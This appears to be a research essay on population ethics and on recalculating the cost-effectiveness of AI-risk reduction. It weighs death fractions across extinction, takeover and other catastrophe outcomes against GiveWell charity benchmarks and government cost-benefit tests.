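Person-affecting views divide into two kinds over the non-identity problem. On *narrow* views, only effects on particular individuals matter, so if we must create either Amy with a barely good life or Bobby with a wonderful one, we may create either. *Wide* views require us to create Bobby. A wide view can treat Amy and Bobby as counterparts, as if they were the same person in two outcomes. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a theory of this sort, and Hare holds that it can matter what would have happened to whoever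 would have been in your position.

In the 2060 example, a wide view pairs the 3 billion people who would be born without the law and die young with the 3 billion who would be born with it and live longer. It treats the difference between their lives like a loss to a single set of people. A wide view can therefore count the benefit of preventing all 10 billion deaths, although on a narrow view the law makes only 7 billion people better off.

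Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that both kinds fail. Against narrow views, Thornley adds a third option to the choice between Amy at a wellbeing of 1 and Bobby at 100, which is to create both at 10. A narrow view must now accept at least one of three uncomfortable verdicts:

- Creating Amy alone is still permissible, although creating both would be better for Amy and would give Bobby a good life.
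- Creating both is permissible, although this cuts Bobby from 100 to 10 just to add Amy with a mediocre life.
- Only creating Bobby alone is permissible. Adding an option that nobody may choose has then made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

The last verdict is like the choice of a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. A defender of narrow views can explain it by saying that once creating both is possible, creating Amy alone gives her a complaint, because she could have been better off. Thornley answers that this complaint backfires, because respecting it means not creating Amy at all. The same reasoning seems to forbid having twins, since each twin could have been slightly better off if the parents had favoured that one.

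The argument against wide views uses two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, with a wellbeing of 1. Pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who would otherwise have a wellbeing of 100. If someone ties the levers together, the only options are to pull both, which creates only Amy, or to pull neither, which creates only Bobby. Pulling both is then wrong on a wide view.

Suppose the levers are no longer tied together, and the person decides about the left one before the right one. If pulling both is still wrong, and pulling the left lever isn't wrong by itself, then pulling the right lever must be wrong for someone who has already created Amy. If past choices make no difference, it must also be wrong for someone who hasn't. That would mean everyone is required to create Bobby, which contradicts the neutrality about creating happy people that the view was meant to protect.

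Anyone who holds a wide view has to reject one of these steps. They could claim that the string between the levers matters, which is hard to believe because the string makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. They could claim that creating Amy is already wrong, but this would forbid people from having a child whenever they could have a happier one later. Or they could claim that the past matters, in which case a woman who already has a child might be obliged to have a happier one.

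The best reply, as one reader put it, is to judge the whole plan. Someone who knows about both levers can create Amy, Bobby, both or neither. The only wrong option is to create Amy alone, because the same number of people could have existed with a better life. Someone who learns about the right lever only after creating Amy has been unlucky but has done nothing wrong. Thornley objected that this reply would forbid a person who knowingly declined to create someone at welfare level 101 from creating someone at level 100 decades later, even though that life would be wonderful. This real drawback seems acceptable for a view on which the next generation's welfare already matters, but the view can no longer allow complete freedom over whether to have children.

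Nobody is killed in any of these cases, so the dilemma gives no reason to count fewer deaths. If Thornley is right that we should reject neutrality, the 20 billion people born after 2060 may count as well and, as Thornley concludes, the case for preventing extinction becomes stronger. For someone who thinks future lives will be good, a count of deaths would then be a minimum estimate of what extinction destroys.

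### Counting later deaths but not absent lives

Many people who accept Narveson's slogan want to count all 10 billion victims, including those born later, but none of the 20 billion who never live. This position is an *asymmetry*, and it is related to the well-known procreative asymmetry, which Li's *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons* defines as the claim that we have a moral reason not to create a life just because it would be miserable, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* illustrates it with a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness. If nobody presses it, there is no Eve to complain. Another button would create Zeke, who would be miserable and so would have grounds for complaint.

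Giving no weight to possible people, whether their lives would be good or awful, has troubling implications. In Thornley's example, Nikita imposes a small burden on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the people she prevents from existing don't count at all, she has acted wrongly.

The procreative asymmetry alone doesn't justify counting the later victims of a catastrophe, though. Someone born in 2030 who dies in 2060 may have had thirty good years. The asymmetry gives no reason against creating a life that isn't miserable, so it takes a separate argument to show why this death matters.

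If every death counts as bad and the life before it earns no credit, each birth before 2060 only makes things worse, and the surest way to reduce the toll is for people to stop having children. This would be an odd basis for an argument against extinction, because it comes close to antinatalism, which *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes as the view that human extinction is better than survival even if the people who would have lived would have been happy.

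A more promising approach counts a death as a harm if the victim could have lived longer. If legislators have only one chance to pass the law, the 3 billion people who exist only without it could not have lived longer, so by this standard they are not harmed. But if another government could still prevent the catastrophe in 2050, those people could have survived, and the deaths of those already born by then count against that government if it fails to act. By 2059 practically every victim is alive and could be saved. Even presentists and narrow necessitarians would then count nearly all of them, so the disagreement is mostly about decisions made long in advance.

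The twins case is again a problem for this approach. If every harm counts and the good in a life does not, it is wrong to create two people whenever each could have been slightly better off. Some asymmetric views avoid this by holding that the good in new lives can offset the bad but is never a reason to create them.

A wide asymmetry comes closest to the intended answer. It pairs the 3 billion younger victims with the 3 billion people who would have lived under the law, so all 10 billion deaths count in the decision. The 20 billion people born after 2060 have no counterparts, so their absence doesn't count. This view still has the problem of the levers.

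Pummer challenges the underlying idea that a death is very bad and never existing isn't bad at all. Suppose something exists for one second and has barely enough of whatever it takes to be a person, perhaps some mental capacity. If it is destroyed, a person has died and lost 80 years of good life. If it had very slightly less of that capacity, it would never have been a person, and nobody would have lost anything. A tiny physical difference would then make a moral difference of 80 years of good life, or 1,080 if people could live that long. Pummer finds such a jump implausible and concludes that never existing can be worse for someone than living. Others accept the jump, and one could also reply that there is no sharp boundary between being a person and not being one. Almost all the victims of a catastrophe in 2060 would be far from that boundary, so the argument casts doubt on ignoring the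 20 billion without making any of the 10 billion deaths matter less.

### Today's people or everyone alive at the time

| View | Deaths that count in the 2060 example | Population to use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 6 billion | Today's people who would still be alive |
| Narrow necessitarianism | 7 billion, or nearer 6 billion if the law quickly changes who is born | Today's survivors, plus a few births |
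| Actualism | 10 billion if the catastrophe happens | Everyone alive at the time |
| Wide asymmetry | 10 billion | Everyone alive at the time |

Actualism justifies the larger figure as a count of the dead, but a narrow actualist can't treat it as the number of people the law would have made better off, because only 7 billion of the victims gain from the law. Deciding whether to pass the law also raises the earlier problem that the verdict changes with the choice. Someone who wants to include everyone alive at the time in a calculation of lives saved therefore has a stronger case under a wide view.

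The later the catastrophe, the more it matters whether the toll includes everyone alive at the time or only people alive today. For an extinction in 2030, counting everyone alive at the time raises the toll by only about 6%. In 2050 it raises the toll by nearly half, and in 2100 the toll becomes about seven times as large. The choice therefore makes little difference for an AI takeover within three years, but for a catastrophe late in the century it matters more than most disputes about how many people would survive.

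## Recalculating lives saved across a mixture of outcomes

A project to reduce AI risk saves lives by making some catastrophes less likely. The number depends on which ones. For each outcome the project affects, multiply the reduction in its probability by its death fraction, its cohort share and the number of people alive today. Adding up the results and dividing by the cost $C$ gives

$$\frac{\text{lives saved}}{\text{dollar}}=\frac{N_0\sum_i \Delta p_i\,f_i\,s_i}{C}.$$

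If we count everyone alive when outcome $i$ occurs, not only people alive today, the population at that date replaces $N_0 s_i$.

The formula weights each outcome's death fraction by $\Delta p_i$, the amount by which the project reduces that outcome's probability, rather than by $p_i$, the probability itself. An outcome that makes up most of the risk therefore adds nothing to the lives saved if the project doesn't change its probability. $\Delta p_i$ is negative if the project makes an outcome more likely.

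### A 10% risk made of five outcomes

Suppose a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe divides as follows. The 35% is Greenblatt's figure for takeovers short of extinction, and the other numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Death fraction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.5% | 100% | 200 million |
| Takeover with survivors | 4% | 35% | 112 million |
| Disempowerment without deaths | 2% | 0% | 0 |
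| Mass-casualty attack | 1% | 2% | 1.6 million |
| War between great powers | 0.5% | 25% | 10 million |
| All five | 10% | 40% on average | 324 million |

Extinction accounts for a quarter of the risk but more than three-fifths of the expected deaths. The attack adds very little to that total, even though it would kill 160 million people if it happened.

The 2022 comparison of charitable causes arrived at $375 per life by assuming that $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk and that everyone dies if the catastrophe happens. That makes 8 million lives. If the money instead removes a hundredth of each of the five risks, the average death fraction of 40% reduces this to 3.2 million. If the catastrophe would come in about ten years, when 92% of today's people will still be alive, 3.0 million of those lives belong to people alive now, and the cost per life is

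$$\frac{\$375}{0.4045\times0.92}\approx \$1{,}000.$$

Counting everyone alive in ten years, about 9 billion people, gives roughly $820.

The 10% in the 2022 comparison was Ord's estimate of existential risk, which excludes attacks and wars from which humanity recovers. Dropping those two rows and scaling the other three up to 10% raises the average death fraction to 46% and lowers the cost to about $890. The small rows don't affect the result much, but the split between extinction and disempowerment does, and there is very little evidence about that split.

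### What the project prevents

The $1,000 figure applies only to a project that cuts all five risks in the same proportion, and few real projects would. The next table keeps the $3 billion and the 92% cohort share but varies which outcomes the money affects. Each project moves 0.1 percentage points of probability.

| What the $3 billion does | Change in the total risk | Present lives saved | Cost per life |
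|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts every risk by a hundredth | −0.1 points | 3.0 million | $1,000 |
| Prevents only attacks | −0.1 points | 150,000 | $20,000 |
| Prevents only wars | −0.1 points | 1.8 million | $1,600 |
| Turns extinction into a takeover that kills 35% | None | 4.8 million | $630 |
| Turns extinction into disempowerment without deaths | None | 7.4 million | $410 |

The two projects that save the most lives leave the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A funder who ranked projects by "reduction in AI risk" would fund neither. A project of this kind might try to give AI systems a lasting reluctance to kill people, which would save lives even if the systems took over. It would not make the survivors any freer, so a funder who cares about their freedom should value the project less than the last column suggests.

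The attack project looks bad because it can't save as many lives as the project that cuts every risk. To do that, it would have to remove 2 percentage points of attack risk, but the total attack risk in this example is only 1 point. It could still be worth funding if it were cheap. Preventing every attack would save about 1.5 million present lives in expectation, so at $1,000 per life it would be worth up to about $1.5 billion.

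"Lowering every risk equally" is also ambiguous. In the top row, each risk falls by 1% of its original value. A project that instead lowered each of the five risks by 0.02 percentage points would have an average death fraction of 32%, because it would reduce the risk of attacks by as much as the risk of extinction. It would save 2.4 million present lives at about $1,260 each.

These sums all assume that people who escape an extinction live out their lives. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* questions the equivalent assumption about the far future. It argues that when a project makes extinction less likely, most of the probability likely moves to outcomes that are only slightly better, such as a world where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. The argument is aimed at people who expect an enormous future, but it also applies to a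 count of present lives. If $3 billion spares 7.4 million people in expectation and they have forty years left, a life-year costs about $10. If the extinction only comes a year later, a life-year costs about $410. How far the probability moves depends on the project. A law that delays a dangerous system by a year and then expires may well gain only that year, whereas a system that turns out to be safe removes that particular danger permanently.

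### Break-even death fractions for government spending

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case needs less correction because it doesn't assume that everyone dies. Their death fraction of 5/9 is close to Greenblatt's 50% for a takeover. It is more useful to ask how low the fraction could go before their package of measures was no longer worth its $400 billion cost.

Their cautious estimate of the benefits is $646 billion, of which Shulman and Thornley attribute $517 billion to Americans already alive in 2025. Both figures are proportional to the death fraction. For Americans alive today, the benefits equal the costs when

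$$f=\frac{5}{9}\times\frac{400}{517}\approx 43\%.$$

| Assumptions | Break-even, all Americans | Break-even, only those alive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | 34% | 43% |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, the rest unchanged | 7% | 9% |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | 2.8% | 3.5% |

At Greenblatt's 50%, the cautious estimate of benefits to people alive today is $465 billion, and the package still passes the cost-benefit test. At the five-outcome example's 40%, the estimate is $376 billion, and the package narrowly fails. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider the better estimate, the package passes easily at both percentages.

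Their definition rules out a death fraction below 5/9, since a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people. A lower fraction makes sense only for a reader who suspects that the 0.1-point risk reduction includes some milder disasters. But a reduction that includes them would also be easier to achieve. Anyone who lowers the death fraction by widening the definition should also raise the risk reduction, and the two changes partly cancel.

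Greenblatt's estimate is about AI takeovers, and most of the package is for pandemics, so it is fairer to test the AI part separately. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for it. At their lowest value per life and highest discount rate, and assuming a takeover would kill half of humanity, the benefit to Americans alive today justifies spending $10 billion if it lowers the risk of a takeover by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 47,000. If a takeover would kill only a tenth of humanity, the necessary reduction is 0.011 points. Both reductions are small, though nobody has shown that a particular programme would achieve either.

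For some measures, the death fraction determines whether the benefits justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that share the cost. With their cautious inputs, the American benefits reach $1 trillion only if the catastrophe kills at least 86% of people. The United States could therefore justify paying the full cost to prevent extinction, but would need partners to prevent a catastrophe that kills half of humanity.

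Jones's recommendation is more sensitive to the mixture. In Jones's full model, a 1% risk that everyone dies justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If the 1% is instead the risk of a catastrophe drawn from the five-outcome mixture, each person's risk of death is 0.4%, and the same equation gives about 6% of GDP a year. That is still well over a thousand times what Shulman and Thornley propose to spend on AI each year.

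### The price of saving a life from malaria

A donor can do better than a government's benchmark. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a list of recommendations from an organisation that looks for the cheapest reliable ways to help people, gives estimated costs per life saved for grants it directed from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 |
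| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 |

Before the correction, AI safety appeared to cost $375 per life saved, one-twelfth as much as the vaccination programme. At the corrected cost of $1,000, the programme is about four and a half times as expensive as AI safety. If only the death toll changes, AI safety becomes more expensive than the programme when the average death fraction falls below about 9%. The break-even fraction is about 12% for vitamin A supplements and about 7% for mosquito nets.

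Another way to make the comparison is to calculate the most a donor should pay for a given reduction in risk. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through the vaccination programme, at $4,500 each, would cost $36 million. With the five-outcome mixture and the 92% cohort share, the same reduction saves about 3,000 lives, which would cost the programme $13 million. A project that achieves this reduction for less than $13 million therefore saves lives for less money than vaccination does. The 2022 comparison assumed a price of $3 million.

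Shulman and Thornley's package fails this test. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 points and the catastrophe kills 5 billion people, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. With their preferred 0.5 points the price is $16,000. Even if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion, the prices would be $50,000 and $10,000. No death fraction makes the package as cheap as malaria prevention, and yet it is a bargain for the US government, which values an American life at $7 million or more. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends much more on the alternative use of the money than on how many people would die. (The AI part might do better than the whole. To match $4,500 per life, its $10 billion would have to lower the risk of a takeover that kills half of humanity by about 0.06 points, nearly thirty times what the government's test requires.)

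A few features of the comparison favour GiveWell's charities. Malaria mostly kills children under 5, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a catastrophe. If the AI project saves a life for $1,000 and each person saved has about forty years left, it costs $25 per life-year. The philosopher David Thorstad derives a benchmark of about $100 from GiveWell's figures, so the AI project is four times as cost-effective, a slightly smaller advantage than before. The evidence for GiveWell's charities is also much stronger, since nobody has measured how much AI safety research lowers the risk of a takeover. GiveWell rates the evidence for three of the programmes as "exceptionally strong" because many trials, or one very good one, have measured their effects.

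However, the next dollar given to global health may achieve less than the average dollar did. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its spending averaged about 16 times the benchmark. A grant that just met the threshold was therefore about half as cost-effective as the average.

### Tractability is the larger uncertainty

The calculations so far use the 2022 comparison's guess that spending $3 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Several people involved in funding work to reduce that risk thought the guess was too optimistic.

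The comparison's figure for biological risks shows how loose these guesses can be. The writer started with an estimate of $250 billion to save 2.4 million lives, or $104,000 per life, but entered $1,000 in the table because the source called its estimate conservative and the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Both reasons are sensible, but neither implies a hundredfold reduction. By comparison, correcting the AI figure for people who would survive the catastrophe or die before it changes the figure by a factor of 2.7.

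Diminishing returns may matter even more. One commenter expected tens of billions of dollars to go into reducing existential risk over the next few decades, and guessed that extra donations would then achieve a tenth to a hundredth as much as the first billion did. That would raise the corrected $1,000 per life to between $10,000 and $100,000, well above GiveWell's range. Other analysts have assumed logarithmic returns for roughly the first $3 billion of spending on AI safety. Each doubling of total spending then removes the same amount of risk, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. On that assumption, increasing total spending from $1 billion to $2.7 billion would raise the cost per life as much as the whole correction for deaths does.

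Suppose that an estimate of tractability could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and an estimate of the death fraction by a factor of 2, and that the errors are independent and roughly log-normal. The cost per life could then be wrong by a factor of about 105. Knowing the exact death fraction would reduce this to 100.

The correction is still useful because assuming that everyone dies can only make the cost per life look too low, whereas an error in tractability could make it look too high or too low. The assumption is also much easier to fix than an error in tractability.

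### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that popular calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. These calculations count vast numbers of future people. They also treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction, and Thorstad does the same, partly for that reason. Some of Thorstad's three criticisms apply much more strongly than others to a count of present lives.

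Thorstad's leading complaint is that people confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in a particular period. If the risk in each of $n$ periods is $r$, the cumulative risk is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

Bostrom once calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise survive on Earth for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to stay at or below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century, and nobody alive now can control it in most of the later ones.

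Assuming that safety work keeps its effect after funding stops can make it look too cost-effective. The error is limited when counting only people alive today, because they have at most about a century at stake, but it can still be significant. The $375 figure covers thirty years of spending and assumes that the work removes a hundredth of the risk over a whole century. With the mixture of outcomes and the risk spread evenly over the hundred years, an average of 47% of today's people would be alive when the catastrophe happened, and the cost would be about $2,000 per present life. If the work lowers the risk only during the thirty years it is funded, it removes 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.1. More of today's people would be alive to benefit, about 87% on average, but the cost would still rise to roughly $3,500, the same as for vitamin A supplements. Research that permanently solves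 a safety problem would keep its effect after the funding stopped, but monitoring and enforcement probably wouldn't.

The next criticism concerns *background risk*, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. Saving humanity from a pandemic achieves less if a war destroys humanity soon afterwards, and this has a large effect on longtermist estimates. Thorstad recalculates the cost per life-year of the $250 billion biosecurity programme, assuming a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes. One set of estimates rises from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000, or to $35,000–$100,000 if the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century.

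The effect on present people is slight. Someone with forty years left who faces the same 20% risk per century loses less than two of those years to it on average. The original estimates failed because they assumed that humanity would last a million years after escaping the pandemic, an assumption that isn't needed to count present lives.

Thorstad's remaining criticism is that the future population may be far smaller than longtermists suppose. One projection puts the number of people still to be born at no more than 20 to 30 billion if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. This doesn't change a count of present lives, but it narrows the gap between that count and one that includes future people. Including future people would then make the loss from extinction perhaps four times as large, rather than trillions of times.

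### A model from 2026

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model includes several parts of the formula above. It scores work on catastrophes in expected life-years saved, sorts effects into six periods, ranging from the next few years to more than 500 years away, and lowers the value of each further grant as a fund receives more money.

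The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, also gives separate weights to life-years saved and life-years "enabled", meaning those lived by people born later. Someone who cares only about existing people can set the weight for enabled life-years to zero. The methodology divides extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes, but not by how many people would die, so it has no separate category for a takeover with survivors. A user could roughly correct for this by adding the expected deaths from smaller disasters to those from extinction. Righetti's epidemic model already uses a range of death tolls, though only for one kind of attack.

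Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how the risk is divided between causes can redirect a significant part of the money, and that how much any project lowers the risk is also uncertain.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* includes an example that gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000 and the AI safety fund about $10^{30}$. With the far future counted this way, multiplying the AI safety fund's score by a death fraction of 40%, 4% or 0.4% would not change the ranking.

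The comparison depends heavily on the user's attitude to risk. If the user discounts the most optimistic 2.5% of simulated results, GiveWell's score barely changes, but the AI fund's falls to about $-2.7\times10^{31}$. This is because the model includes a chance that the fund makes extinction more likely (a negative $\Delta p$), which outweighs the benefits once the best results count for less. Counting only present lives would remove the astronomical numbers but not the possibility of doing harm. As a hypothetical example, if a project had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected reduction would be 0.02 points, and the cost per life would be five times as high as if it always worked.

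### Does the death toll change what anyone should do?

Greenblatt wrote in the Redwood Research notes that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't matter much in practice. On typical worldviews, someone who expects 25% of people to die in a takeover should act much like someone who expects 90%.

For a yes-or-no decision about a single project, this is usually right. Moving from 25% to 90% multiplies the lives saved by 3.6, so it changes the decision only if the project would pass at 90% by a factor of less than 3.6. The project behind the $375 figure costs about $1,630 per present life at 25% and $450 at 90%, both well below GiveWell's prices. If the ratio of benefits to costs could be anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred, with every factor of ten equally likely, the switch would reverse about one decision in seven.

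In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the $400 billion package fails a cost-benefit test if the death toll is 25% but passes if it is 90%. The benefits to Americans alive today are about $230 billion and $840 billion, respectively. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred risk reduction, the package passes at both death tolls.

The claim is much weaker for decisions about *how much* to spend, because the best budget depends heavily on the death toll. In Jones's model, with a 1% risk of takeover, the best level of spending is less than 1% of GDP if a takeover would kill a quarter of people and nearly 15% if it would kill nine-tenths.

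Greenblatt's claim also depends on valuing the future. Greenblatt points out that a takeover without extinction would still disempower humanity and probably make the future much less good. If that loss is a hundred times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, the difference between 25% and 90% changes the total harm by less than 1%. If the loss is instead only the 25 billion or so future lives that low fertility would leave, the harm is about a fifth greater at 90% than at 25%. For someone who counts only present deaths, it is 3.6 times as great.

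A takeover's death toll matters most when choosing between projects that prevent different disasters. Suppose one project lowers the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and another, at the same cost, lowers the risk of a war that kills a quarter of humanity by 0.2 percentage points. If a takeover also kills a quarter, the war project saves twice as many lives. If a takeover kills 90%, the takeover project saves nearly twice as many. Death tolls also matter for measures that would reduce deaths during failed takeover attempts without stopping a takeover in the long run, a possibility Greenblatt mentions. To someone counting deaths, the value of these measures depends entirely on how many people would otherwise die in those attempts, and an estimate of the total death toll doesn't provide that number.
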